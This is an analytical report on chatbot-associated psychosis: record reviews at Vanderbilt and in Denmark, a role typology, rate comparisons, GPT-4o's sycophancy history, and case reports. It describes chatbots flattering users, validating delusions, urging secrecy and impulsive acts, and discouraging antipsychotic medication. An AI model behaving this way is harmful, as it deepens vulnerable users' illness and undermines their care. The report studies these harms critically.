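| Amplifier | 18 | 64.3% | 46% to 79% |
| Object | 6 | 21.4% | 10% to 40% |
| Catalyst | 3 | 10.7% | 4% to 27% |
| Co-author or unclassified | 1 | 3.6% | 1% to 18% |

Published reports disagree about the last patient. Lishchuk counts one co-author case, whereas Liu and Lee both report no co-author cases and one patient who fitted none of the four roles. Their version is more likely to be right, because Lishchuk makes other numerical errors, giving 18 of 28 as 63.4% and one of 28 as 4.6%.

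### Where the four roles come from

Matthew Flathers, Spencer Roux and John Torous proposed the same four roles earlier in 2026, in *Beyond artificial intelligence psychosis*. The paper appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health*, not in *The Lancet* as Harvard Gazette says. Lee reports that the Vanderbilt team used this typology. That is very probably right, because the names are the same and the definitions that Lishchuk gives are almost identical, though the abstract of the team's preprint doesn't credit anyone for the four categories.

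The typology's authors include a software engineer, a psychiatrist and a person who has lived with schizophrenia. They argue that "AI psychosis" lumps together different problems that need different responses. Their abstract, which Torous's Division of Digital Psychiatry in Boston has put on its website, opens with four cases:

- An Australian woman's early psychotic symptoms got worse when a chatbot validated her distorted beliefs.
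- A father asked a question about pi and went on to spend more than 300 hours with a chatbot, ending up with delusions about formulas that could alter reality.
- A man broke into Windsor Castle with a crossbow after his chatbot companion had encouraged his plan for an assassination.
- A Florida man's grief at losing access to a ChatGPT persona ended in a fatal encounter with the police.

Torous gives the Windsor Castle case as an example of co-authorship. The other cases seem to illustrate the chatbot as amplifier (the Australian woman), catalyst (the father) and object (the Florida man).

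The chatbot's role can affect what a doctor should do. Torous imagines someone who is developing schizophrenia and comes to believe that a chatbot has supernatural powers. The chatbot is the object of the delusion, and taking it away would probably not stop the illness. He also imagines someone who is managing a mental illness well until a fake romance with a chatbot keeps them awake all night and away from other people. This chatbot is an amplifier, and the person seems more likely to improve without it.

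Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) suggest in *Characterizing the spiral* that amplifiers and catalysts may also work through different psychology. People with psychosis tend to jump to conclusions and to see intentions where there are none, and an agreeable chatbot may strengthen both habits. For people who were healthy beforehand, the researchers think a better comparison is how people come to believe a conspiracy theory or get drawn into a cult. They present this as a hypothesis, and it would need testing on patients whose histories are much better documented than those in press reports.

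### One patient can fit several roles

The four roles describe three different aspects of a case. Catalyst and amplifier are about whether the symptoms or the chatbot's influence came first, co-author is about how the belief grew, and object is about what the person believes. The imaginary woman could fit three of the roles if she suspected her employer before she used the chatbot, worked out the conspiracy with it, and finally decided that it was conscious.

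The counts add up to 28, so each patient appears under only one heading. Another team could have chosen different headings from the same notes. One of the typology's own examples, the Florida man, is ambiguous. He appears to be the 35-year-old who believed he had reached a sentient being named Juliet through ChatGPT. He already had a severe mental illness, so the chatbot could have been an amplifier as well as the object.

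The object role fits especially poorly in a group defined by harm from chatbot use, because a chatbot can be the object of a delusion without making anyone more ill, as in Torous's schizophrenia example. The label therefore doesn't explain how the chatbot made these six patients worse. If all six already had symptoms, the chatbot could have amplified the illness in 24 of the 28 patients (86%), but if all six had been well, there would be nine catalyst cases instead of three.

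Co-authorship is hard to recognise without transcripts. A clinician might write that ChatGPT "agrees she is being followed", which suggests the chatbot was an amplifier. To identify a co-author, a rater would need to know who first suggested who owned the grey car, who supplied the motive and how the story changed from week to week. Clinicians seldom record that much detail about a conversation they have not seen, so the raters could have found no co-authors even if there were several.

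Augustin and colleagues define AI-associated delusions as lasting false beliefs that a person and a chatbot actively build together, and they recommend using transcripts to record how such beliefs develop. By that definition, most cases would involve some co-authorship. The Vanderbilt study found almost no cases in which the chatbot was a co-author, but it had no transcripts, so this is weak evidence against their view.

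The result also depends on how broadly the raters understood the role of co-author. In his Harvard Gazette interview, Torous describes a co-author as a chatbot that encourages risky actions through a story that develops over time. The imaginary woman's conspiracy might not fit that description if she never acted on it.

### What counts as "previously well"

The number of cases in which the chatbot was rated a catalyst depends on what clinicians recorded about the time before the patient used it. Psychosis often begins with a prodrome, an early phase in which a person may sleep badly, withdraw from friends or become vaguely suspicious. It can last for months, and often nobody recognises it until later. If the imaginary woman had felt watched at work for two months and told nobody, her clinicians might have recorded that she was previously well. The raters would then judge the chatbot to be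 a catalyst, although it had amplified an illness that was already developing.

There is some reason to expect symptoms to come first. According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, people in a first episode of psychosis often use search engines to look up the strange things they are starting to perceive, and a chatbot can take the search engine's place. This gives Sheffield's "hungry for answers" explanation some support from outside her study. Olisaeloka and colleagues think influence could run both ways, with a vulnerable person turning to a chatbot and heavy use then making the illness worse.

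Raters could also mistake a catalyst for an amplifier. Someone with a firm delusion may reinterpret the past and insist that her employer has been following her for years. If her clinician writes "long-standing suspicions" and no relative corrects this, the notes will wrongly indicate that her symptoms began before she used the chatbot.

There is also no single standard for being well. The typology's abstract refers to "previously healthy individuals". Torous first describes the catalyst as acting on someone with no history of psychotic illness, and later on someone who was not likely to develop it. A man with a history of depression and a mother with schizophrenia could meet Torous's first description but not the second. Clinical notes cannot establish that any of the 17 first-episode patients would have stayed well without the chatbot.

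The meaning of "amplifier" also varies. Torous reserves it for patients with a documented history of psychosis or delusions, but the Vanderbilt raters must have used it more broadly. Seventeen of the 28 patients were in their first episode of psychosis, and only ten patients were outside the amplifier category, so at least seven patients with no previous psychosis must have been in it. Lehrer, in *What is 'AI Psychosis'?*, a post on a personal blog, also understands the role broadly, as including prodromal symptoms.

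The preprint concludes that AI most often worsened "an existing condition", but for some of these seven or more patients that condition may have been a few weeks of unease rather than the long-standing illness the phrase suggests. Perhaps they would have become psychotic anyway, only later or less severely, which is how Sarma describes exacerbation in UCSF Magazine. Or the unease might have passed if a chatbot had not agreed with it. In Hudon and Stip's model, a chatbot could be the extra stress that triggers psychosis in a vulnerable person. The raters could have chosen "amplifier" in either case, so readers can't tell from the label whether the patient would have had a psychotic episode without the chatbot.

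### Can a chatbot make a healthy person psychotic?

The raters chose amplifier for 18 of these 21 patients and catalyst for 3, a split unlikely to be due to chance. If they had been equally likely to choose either role, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur in only about 1.5 of every 1,000 such studies.

The share of catalysts is much less certain, with an interval from about 4% to 27%.

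A few mistaken ratings could change the share of catalyst cases almost as much as chance could. The number would fall from three to one if two of those patients had early symptoms that nobody noticed, and it would rise to seven (25%) if four of the first-episode patients in the amplifier category had been well when they began using a chatbot.

The team may also have missed some catalyst cases by requiring a primary diagnosis that included psychosis. If Augustin and colleagues are right about healthy people, some may develop a strange belief without the other signs that would lead a doctor to diagnose psychosis. Others, such as a man who spends 300 hours on a worthless theory and then gives it up, may never see a psychiatrist or appear in a hospital's records.

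Even a correct rating would not prove that the chatbot caused the illness, because the timing could be a coincidence or the illness could have another cause. The first published case of new-onset psychosis linked to a chatbot, for example, also involved sleep deprivation and drug use. Torous considers the catalyst role "very hard to prove", and Augustin and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that no reported case had established that a chatbot caused a delusion.

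To test whether chatbots cause psychosis, researchers would have to follow people with no sign of it, record how they use chatbots, and compare how many heavy users and non-users later have a first episode. They would also need to account for family history, drug use and sleep, and find out whether any sleep loss came before the heavy use or resulted from it.

The study gives little support to the claim that chatbots commonly make healthy people psychotic. It found three possible cases among all the people who received mental health care at a large medical centre over 40 months. That fits Torous's impression that catalysts are very rare, and Sarma's similar view. The study cannot rule out that chatbots sometimes have this effect, because the notes may not reveal some cases and the three patients in the catalyst category may be real examples. The evidence better supports the narrower claim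 that when clinicians link a chatbot to someone's psychosis in their notes, they usually describe a person who was already becoming unwell.

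## How common the cases were, and why most came after May 2024

Twenty-eight cases among 215,712 patients is a rate of about 13 per 100,000, or one patient in 7,700. Because the count is so small, chance could have shifted the rate, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 9 to 19 per 100,000. In their preprint, Bergson and colleagues called AI psychosis "an infrequent but real phenomenon". The rate also depends on which patients are included in the denominator and how many cases never appeared in the notes.

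### What the rate is a share of

The 215,712 people include everyone who received mental health care at one medical centre over 40 months, and most of them presumably never had psychosis. Someone who saw a doctor once about insomnia in January 2023 counts as much as someone the centre treated for schizophrenia throughout. People averaged only 2.7 encounters each, which gave clinicians few chances to notice and record chatbot use.

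The rate must be higher among patients with psychosis, because the same 28 cases belong to a smaller group. If 10,000 of the patients had psychosis, the rate among them would be 0.28%, or about one in 360. If 1,000 of those 10,000 used a chatbot, the rate among chatbot users with psychosis would be 2.8%. Both totals are made up, but they show how much the rate depends on which group is counted, even when the number of cases stays the same.

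The 28 patients make up 62% of the 45 whose notes recorded chatbot use. That isn't the risk for a chatbot user with psychosis either, because doctors are much more likely to record chatbot use that seems harmful than use that seems harmless. None of these numbers gives the risk for chatbot users in general, most of whom have never seen a psychiatrist.

The 0.013% figure covers the whole study period, so it is not a yearly rate either. There were about eight cases a year, but calculating a yearly rate would also require the number of people the centre treated each year, and many of the 215,712 probably came in only one or two years. The overall rate also doesn't show that cases became more frequent, rising from about one every four months before May 2024 to about one a month afterwards.

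### Missed cases and mistaken ones

The true number of cases is probably higher than 28, mainly because clinicians' notes leave out so much chatbot use. Another 28 patients had AI-related psychotic content, but their notes showed no chatbot use. If a chatbot had worsened the psychosis of half of them, there would be 42 cases, or 19 per 100,000. Including all of them would double the rate based on the original 28 cases, which is the most this group could add.

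Patients whose notes do not mention AI could add many more. Surveys give some idea of how much use the notes miss. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study at a German outpatient clinic, cites estimates that roughly 25% to 50% of people use these chatbots for mental health. The estimates come from the general population in Germany and the UK and from chatbot users in the United States, and there are hardly any for people in treatment. The University of Michigan Medical School article cites lower figures from the research organisation RAND: 13% of Americans aged 12 to 21, and 22% of those aged 18 to 21, seek mental health advice from generative AI.

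Vanderbilt clinicians documented chatbot use of any kind in just 45 patients with psychosis. If the centre had 10,000 such patients and only a tenth of them used a chatbot, clinicians would have recorded fewer than one user in twenty. Most of the unrecorded users may have come to no harm, though, so clinicians may have recorded a much larger share of AI psychosis cases than of chatbot users.

The rate could also be too high, because the raters may have blamed a chatbot for psychosis that would have taken the same course without one. If they were wrong about nine of the 28 patients, the rate would fall to about 9 per 100,000.

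Both errors probably occurred. If seven of the 28 ratings were wrong and the notes captured only one real case in five, the true number would be 105, or about one patient in 2,050. Missed cases can change the rate more than mistaken ones, because at most 28 ratings can be wrong, while the number of missed cases has no such limit. But even if the notes had missed nine cases out of ten, the rate would be only 0.13%, or one patient in 770. "Infrequent" is therefore a fairly safe description for people in mental health care as a whole, though it may not be for people in a first episode of psychosis who talk to a chatbot every night.

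### OpenAI's estimates for ChatGPT users

OpenAI can look for signs of psychosis in what its users type, even if they never see a doctor. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.07% of the users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025), so 0.07% would be about 560,000 people a week.

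That share is more than five times the Vanderbilt rate, but it measures something else. OpenAI included mania, and it did not diagnose anyone or estimate how many of these people ChatGPT had made worse. It pointed out that such symptoms occur in every society, so some users will have them whatever a chatbot does. A man with schizophrenia who tells ChatGPT about the voices he hears could be part of the 0.07% even if it gives him excellent advice. At Vanderbilt, he might have been in the neutral use group.

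The periods also differ, since OpenAI's estimate covers a single week. The share for a whole year would be 0.07% if the same people showed signs every week, and could reach 3.6% if they were different people each week. It is presumably somewhere in between, but the weekly figure isn't enough to determine where.

False positives could also make up much of such a small percentage. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. If a system wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, those errors alone would amount to 0.05% of users, most of the 0.07%. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of the real cases. It also warns that small differences in measurement can change its estimates substantially.

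OpenAI's share of messages, 0.01%, is close to Vanderbilt's 0.013% only by coincidence, because it depends partly on how many messages each user sends. If 10,000 users each sent 100 messages a week, OpenAI's estimates would imply that seven users and 100 of the million messages showed possible signs, or about 14 messages for each of the seven. If those seven each sent twice as many such messages, the share of messages would roughly double, to 0.02%, without anyone else becoming ill.

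The Vanderbilt team counted each patient once, however many messages or appointments there had been. To estimate the number of such patients from the number of these messages, one would need to know how many messages each person sent, and how many of those people see a doctor, receive a diagnosis of psychosis and mention the chatbot.

### Twenty-four of the 28 cases

Psychiatric News reports that 24 of the 28 patients (85.7%) presented after OpenAI released its GPT-4o model in May 2024. The researchers noted that the timing coincided with the documented sycophancy of GPT-4o, which they described as "more sycophantic" in the preprint.

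About 57% of the search period fell after the release, so 16 cases would have fallen there if they had been spread evenly. If cases were equally likely at any time in the search period, 24 or more would fall after the release in only about one of every 800 such studies. The monthly number of cases was about 4.5 times as high after the release as before it, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.6 to 18 times. Recorded cases therefore almost certainly became more frequent, but the size of the increase is unclear.

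The dates are those of the medical contacts. Lishchuk writes that most of the interactions with chatbots took place after the release, but a patient who came to hospital in June 2024 could have had the important conversations in April, with an older model. A few cases dated soon after the release might therefore belong before it.

A bigger difficulty is that patients who fell ill after GPT-4o's release may not have used GPT-4o. The model also changed several times, and for part of the period most people were no longer using it.

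### The history of GPT-4o

In the year after releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. The most notorious began on April 24, 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour could raise safety concerns, including about mental health.

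OpenAI trains its models using several scores, called reward signals. For this update it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, a few expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because the standard test results were good and the small number of users who tried the model liked it. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see the problem and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore the earlier version, which took about a day. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

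This update was therefore in use for about five days, less than 1% of the time between GPT-4o's release and the end of the Vanderbilt search. It can't account for many of the 24 cases unless a few days of flattery did lasting damage. The sycophancy explanation works only if GPT-4o was also unusually agreeable during the rest of the time it was available.

There is some evidence that it was. OpenAI says its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while before the April update. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes the model as known for a people-pleasing style. Tests that give the same delusional prompts to different models are better evidence than reputation, but they can't show which model a patient in Nashville was using.

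By August 2025 fewer people were using GPT-4o. OpenAI withdrew it that month, then brought it back for paying subscribers after an outcry, according to The Decoder. Some subscribers had told the company that they preferred its warmth and conversational style, according to OpenAI (2026). By January 2026 only 0.1% of users were choosing it each day, and on February 13 OpenAI permanently removed it from ChatGPT. Other companies could still build it into their own products, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

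About eight of the 23 months after GPT-4o's release came after OpenAI first withdrew it. A patient who fell ill in December 2025 was probably using a newer model, unless they were a subscriber who had kept GPT-4o.

"ChatGPT" was the matching keyword for 15 of the 28 patients. Only four cases came before the release, so between 11 and 15 of the 24 later cases must have matched on that word. But the name alone does not identify which version a patient used, and few psychiatrists would think to ask.

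### More users and more questions

ChatGPT's weekly users grew over the same period, from 100 million in 2023 (according to Tech.eu) to 500 million in April 2025 (according to OpenAI) and more than 800 million that October. More people with psychosis using chatbots would mean more cases, even if the chatbots became no more agreeable.

A rough calculation shows how much growth could explain. Suppose that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users until GPT-4o's release, then grew in a straight line to 800 million in October 2025 and stayed there until the search ended. Multiplying users by time gives

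- before the release: 17.4 months × 100 million = 1.7 billion user-months
- after the release: (16.8 months × 450 million) + (6.3 months × 800 million) = 12.6 billion user-months

About 88% of all use would then have come after the release. If cases were proportional to use, 24 or 25 of the 28 would also have come after it, which is almost exactly what the team found.

The agreement is not strong evidence, because the numbers are for worldwide use. People around Nashville may have taken up ChatGPT earlier than people elsewhere, which would make their later growth slower. If use among Vanderbilt's patients only tripled over the same months, the calculation would give 21 later cases, which is still closer to 24 than to 16. Growth in use could therefore explain most or perhaps all of the increase, but slower growth combined with a more harmful model could produce the same count.

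People also began using ChatGPT differently. In May 2025, OpenAI wrote that users were turning to it for "deeply personal advice", which the company had not seen as much a year earlier. A chatbot has more opportunity to reinforce a delusion when someone asks about the neighbours than when they ask about a spreadsheet, so this shift could raise the number of cases without any change in the model. But people may confide more in a chatbot because it is agreeable, in which case sycophancy would have contributed to the shift.

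The other rival explanation is that clinicians became more likely to ask about chatbot use. Newspapers and professional bodies gave them many reasons to during 2025. The *New York Times* ran an article about people whom a chatbot's answers had sent "spiraling", and Georgetown Law responded with a *Tech Brief* on sycophancy. The American Psychiatric Association published a special report and an accompanying podcast on AI-induced psychosis. Taylor, the Michigan psychiatrist, began asking his patients after hearing of such cases but before treating one.

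If clinicians went from recording 10% of real cases to recording 45%, the monthly count would rise 4.5-fold even if no more people became ill. Publicity may also have changed how clinicians worded their notes. A doctor who has read about AI psychosis might write that ChatGPT "reinforced his paranoia", when two years earlier the same doctor would have written that the patient was spending a lot of time online. The raters would have found the first note much more persuasive, and the second might not have contained any of the search words.

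But press coverage only took off in 2025. It could not explain an increase in the second half of 2024, if there was one.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Splitting the cases at a single date cannot show whether they jumped when GPT-4o arrived or rose gradually through the whole period. A gradual rise would also put most cases after May 2024, just as it would put most of them after any other date around then. The three explanations do predict different patterns from month to month:

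| Explanation | AI psychosis cases | Neutral use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's sycophancy | Rise from mid-2024, then level off or fall after August 2025 | Rises less |
| More users | Rise steadily until the search ends | Rises at a similar pace |
| More clinicians asking | Rise mostly from 2025 | Also rises mostly from 2025 |

In practice, the patterns would be less clear, because patients may reach a hospital months after the relevant conversations. The small numbers are an even bigger obstacle. If neutral use had not grown at all, 10 of the 17 patients in that group would have come after May 2024. Even that large a difference from 24 of 28 would not be statistically significant (p = 0.07 by Fisher's exact test). A useful comparison would need records from several hospitals.

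The records could also show whether clinicians were asking about chatbots more often, because a doctor who asks may note that the patient does not use them. More frequent asking would be a good explanation for the increase in cases if these negative answers rose at the same rate, and a poor one if they did not rise.

Chat logs might show which model a patient used, which medical records will rarely do. With logs like those in the UCSF and Stanford University study that López González describes, researchers could compare the dates of conversations with the dates of OpenAI's updates. For example, they could check whether a patient's beliefs became firmer during the five days of the April 2025 update, or whether anything changed when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o that August.

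OpenAI has the best data. After August 2025, some subscribers kept using GPT-4o while most people used newer models. Comparing the two groups over the same months would remove the effects of growth and publicity. It would not be a fair test, though, because people who fought to keep GPT-4o may have been unusually attached to it, and perhaps unusually vulnerable.

A randomised comparison would avoid that problem, and OpenAI already runs such comparisons. Before the April update, it gave the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares people using two versions of a product, and looked at their ratings and how much they used ChatGPT. In a similar test, it could also count the users in each group who show signs of psychosis or mania.

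The trial would have to be large because such signs are rare. If 0.07% of users show them in a given week, OpenAI would need about 110,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 50% increase. That is fewer than one in 2,000 of the people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025. Deliberately giving people a model that might make them ill would be unethical, but OpenAI could count these signs in the trials it already runs before a launch, and stop a trial if the groups' rates began to differ.

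Even then, a higher number of worrying messages might not mean that anyone had become more ill, because people may tell an agreeable chatbot about strange beliefs they would have kept from a more sceptical one. OpenAI would also have to find out what happened to the people who sent the messages.

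## What other patient records, case reports and clinicians show

Østergaard had to invent the cases in his 2023 editorial, but he later searched real patient records, before the Vanderbilt team published its study. In 2026 he and two colleagues reported on notes from the Psychiatric Services of the Central Denmark Region, which provide inpatient, outpatient and emergency care in an area of about 1.4 million people.

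### The Danish record review

The review covered 53,974 patients who had at least one contact with the services between September 1, 2022 and June 12, 2025. Staff wrote 10,712,856 notes in that time, or nearly 200 per patient. The researchers asked ChatGPT for likely misspellings, then searched the notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten variant spellings of each, such as "chatbox" and "Chat GTP".

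Only 181 notes, about 126 patients, contained one of these words. Two of the researchers read the notes independently and discussed any disagreements until they reached a consensus. They were looking for signs that a chatbot had potentially contributed to psychiatric symptoms of any kind, and they found such signs for 38 patients:

- 11 had delusions.
- 6 had suicidal thoughts or had harmed themselves.
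- 5 had eating disorders.
- The other 16 fell into seven smaller categories, including mania, obsessions or compulsions, depression and anxiety.

The researchers did not describe individual cases because doing so could identify patients. They said the notes resembled earlier reports, in which people had used chatbots compulsively to relieve an obsession, to count calories or to look up suicide methods. They also found 32 patients who used a chatbot in ways that might help them, such as to understand their illness or feel less lonely, and 20 who used one for practical tasks.

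At Vanderbilt, Bergson and colleagues included only patients with psychosis, so their study doesn't show whether psychosis is the main problem that clinicians connect with chatbots. The Danish researchers looked for every kind of harm and found that delusions were the most common. However, Østergaard had been warning about delusions since 2023, and members of his group judged the notes. In Aarhus University's *New research*, he says that the study supports the group's hypothesis.

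Age looks less important in the Danish data. The 38 patients whom a chatbot seemed to have harmed had a median age of 28, close to the 27.5 of Vanderbilt's AI psychosis group, but they were no younger than the Danish services' patients overall, whose median age was 27.

### Can the two rates be compared?

| | Central Denmark Region | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Search period | September 2022 to June 2025 | December 2022 to April 2026 |
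| Patients | 53,974 | 215,712 |
| Search words | "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and variant spellings | Words such as "ChatGPT" and "AI" |
| People reading the notes | 2 | 3 |
| What counted as a case | Possible harm of any psychiatric kind | Psychosis that a chatbot had worsened or set off |
| Cases | 38, including 11 with delusions | 28 |
| Cases per 100,000 patients | 70, or 20 for delusions alone | 13 |

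For delusions alone, the Danish rate is about 1.6 times as high as Vanderbilt's, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.7 to 3.3, so chance could explain the difference. The overall Danish rate looks more than five times as high, but most of the Danish cases were not mainly about delusions.

The true rates may still differ, because the studies' designs differ in ways that push the numbers in opposite directions. The Danish team probably missed more cases because it didn't search for "AI" and stopped ten months earlier. At Vanderbilt, "ChatGPT" was the matching word for only 15 of the 28 patients. If none of the other 13 had "chatbot" in their notes, the Danish search terms would have missed them all, and Vanderbilt's rate would have been 7 per 100,000.

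On the other hand, the Danish patients were in specialist psychiatric services, so they were probably more seriously ill on average than Vanderbilt's mental health patients. The Danish team also used a looser criterion, since a chatbot only had to have potentially contributed. Nobody knows how large these effects are, so the two rates can't usefully be compared. The Danish researchers warn against treating their count as a rate of harm, because staff had not systematically asked patients about chatbots.

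The number of Danish notes containing a search term rose over time, and Østergaard thinks part of the increase came from greater awareness among staff. But his search ended on June 12, 2025, the day before the *New York Times* article about people sent "spiraling" by a chatbot's answers. The publicity after that date cannot have influenced the Danish notes, though it may have influenced Vanderbilt's.

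Aarhus University also quotes Østergaard as calling the recorded cases "the tip of the iceberg". He may well be right, but the 38 cases don't show how many others went unrecorded. The team did not report how many of the patients were in a first episode of psychosis, so the review cannot confirm or contradict Vanderbilt's main result.

### The San Francisco case

Case reports include personal details that the Danish team had to leave out. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes Ms A, a 26-year-old woman treated at the University of California, San Francisco. She was a medical professional who had worked with language models and understood how they function. She took the antidepressant venlafaxine and the stimulant methylphenidate for depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). She had no history of psychosis or mania.

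After a 36-hour on-call shift had left her badly short of sleep, she began using GPT-4o. She asked it everyday questions, and also whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. She then spent another night awake with the chatbot, giving it more details about him and telling it to use "magical realism energy".

ChatGPT told her that it could never replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also gave her a long list of traces he had left online and said that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As she became more convinced that he had left a digital self she could talk to, it told her she was not crazy and was "at the edge of something".

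Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated, talking fast and jumping from one idea to another. She believed that she could communicate with her brother and that ChatGPT was testing her. Her doctors stopped the stimulant, gradually withdrew the antidepressant and tried three antipsychotics in turn. Her delusions disappeared on the third, cariprazine, which she took with clonazepam to help her sleep. She went home after seven days with a diagnosis of unspecified psychosis, though her doctors still had to rule out bipolar disorder. She would have been typical of Vanderbilt's AI psychosis group in her age, diagnosis and lack of earlier psychosis.

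Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the cariprazine and restarted the antidepressant and the stimulant. Ms A also went back to using ChatGPT. She named it Alfred, after Batman's butler, and asked it for a form of therapy. It was now running on GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Three months later, after losing sleep while travelling by air, she again believed she was in contact with her brother. She also thought ChatGPT was "phishing" her and taking over her phone. She returned to hospital, responded to cariprazine again and left after three days, planning to use ChatGPT only for work.

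### What the chat logs add

Without the logs, Ms A's notes might have recorded only that she believed she was talking to her brother through ChatGPT. A Vanderbilt rater could have read that as describing a catalyst, an amplifier or an object. The logs show that it was Ms A who wanted to reach her brother, and that the chatbot resisted at first but then gave her material that made the idea easier to believe.

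The logs also help to date the start of the delusion. Joseph Pierre, the psychiatrist who led the report, says in Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* that the idea of communicating with her brother arose only during the night of heavy chatbot use and had "no precursor". She had been curious about a digital version of him slightly earlier, so Pierre presumably means that she had not yet believed she could reach him. Pierre and colleagues conclude that the chatbot helped to form the delusion, unlike a television that a patient believes is sending messages. The logs support that conclusion well, but they can't show whether she would have become psychotic without the chatbot.

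One way to test a suspected cause is to see whether the illness returns when the patient is exposed to it again. Ms A did go back to the chatbot, and her psychosis did return, but several other things had changed back as well:

| | First episode | Relapse |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulant and antidepressant | Yes | Yes |
| Recent loss of sleep | Yes | Yes |
| Heavy chatbot use | Yes | Yes |
| Taking an antipsychotic | No | No, she had stopped |
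| Chatbot encouraged the delusion | Yes | Largely not |

Only the last row differs, and she became psychotic both times. Pierre and colleagues acknowledge that the relapse is consistent with the chatbot's role being more coincidental than causal. But the relapse does not rule out a causal role, because a delusion may come back more easily than it first forms. GPT-4o could have helped to create a belief that later returned with little encouragement.

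The effects of the chatbot and the lack of sleep can't be separated in Ms A's case, because nobody can know how she would have fared after the same sleepless nights without a chatbot, or after the same conversations with enough sleep. Amandeep Jutla, a neuropsychiatrist who did not treat her, told Live Science that the chatbot was probably not the only cause but may have contributed.

### A case without drugs or earlier illness

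A Danish report from August 2026, *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference*, rules out more of the alternative explanations. Østergaard wrote it with the psychiatrist who had treated the patient, a man in his twenties. The patient did not use drugs, and neither he nor his family had a history of mental illness. His smartwatch recorded about eight hours of sleep on most nights, although his family said he had slept less than usual on a trip early in the illness.

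About three months before he went to hospital, the man uploaded about 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. The answer impressed him, and he began to use the chatbot intensively. Over the next four weeks he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement that could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT repeatedly confirmed this and urged him not to tell people who did not understand him. He spent two days wandering the grounds of the Danish parliament until the security service asked him to leave, and later offered his help to several prominent politicians. His family then took him to a psychiatric emergency department.

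He told staff there that some of his ideas had developed in conversations with ChatGPT, but nobody asked more about it. About six months after leaving hospital, he read a newspaper article on chatbots and delusions whose author had looked for Danish cases and found none. He contacted the journalist, and his psychiatrist then read the full chat log. His doctors had considered a short-lived psychotic disorder as well as a manic episode with psychotic symptoms, but the log showed how grandiose his beliefs had been, which settled the diagnosis as the latter.

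The log shows that his intensive use began about a month before his family noticed a change in him. Few clinical notes could establish that order. Giving a chatbot 200 pages of a diary may still have been an early sign of mania itself.

The man is sure that he would not have fallen ill without ChatGPT. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* fully endorses his view, though it concedes that nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. One case cannot justify that much confidence. He was under severe strain, with a thesis to finish, a dying relative and two newly ill parents. People also often have their first manic episode in their twenties. He was well and working seven months after leaving hospital, but that is too soon to know whether he will have another episode.

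A later episode can change how doctors understand an earlier one. The 13-year-old girl in London recovered from her manic symptoms in three weeks but had a depressive episode about two months after she first came to hospital. Her doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder. According to Aquilina, she also had a family history of mood disorder, had probably caught a virus and had been drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks.

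### Drugs, and advice against treatment

In the London case reported by Shah and Morrin, a man in his thirties took about ten grams of dried magic mushrooms, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, and then slept for a total of about five hours over six nights. He came to believe that his brain had been rewired and perfected. ChatGPT encouraged such ideas, but Shah and Morrin think the drugs are the more likely cause of his illness.

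The transcript is stronger evidence about his treatment. Doctors in the emergency department prescribed the antipsychotic olanzapine, and ChatGPT then discouraged him from taking it. He refused the drug and said that advice from a chatbot had influenced his decision. He agreed to take it only after he was admitted to a psychiatric ward.

The 19-year-old described by Palaniyappan and Krishnadas had a similar problem. He called his chatbot Noah and told it he was worried about his medication. It agreed that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses. His team learned this from a peer-support worker who had won his trust. They switched him to monthly injections and helped him use the chatbot less, and over about three months he held his delusions less firmly. Because the team changed several things at once, nobody can tell which helped most.

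A chatbot's effect on treatment may be easier to establish than its effect on a belief. A delusion can develop gradually for many reasons, whereas a patient refuses a dose on a particular date and can often explain why. None of the four roles that the Vanderbilt raters could assign describes a chatbot leading a patient to refuse treatment, though this could keep someone ill for months.

### The *New York Times* canvass

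Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026) summarises accounts that more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists gave the *New York Times*, which published them in January 2026. Their experiences were overwhelmingly negative, and one clinician called a chatbot a patient's "meth". They also mentioned some benefits, such as practising skills or having a nonjudgmental sounding board.

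A psychologist at Vanderbilt described seven patients in one year whose delusions had escalated after long conversations with AI. Some of the seven had no earlier mental illness. Some of the patients came to believe that a person they were attracted to was sending them secret spiritual messages, or that dead relatives were communicating through digital signals.

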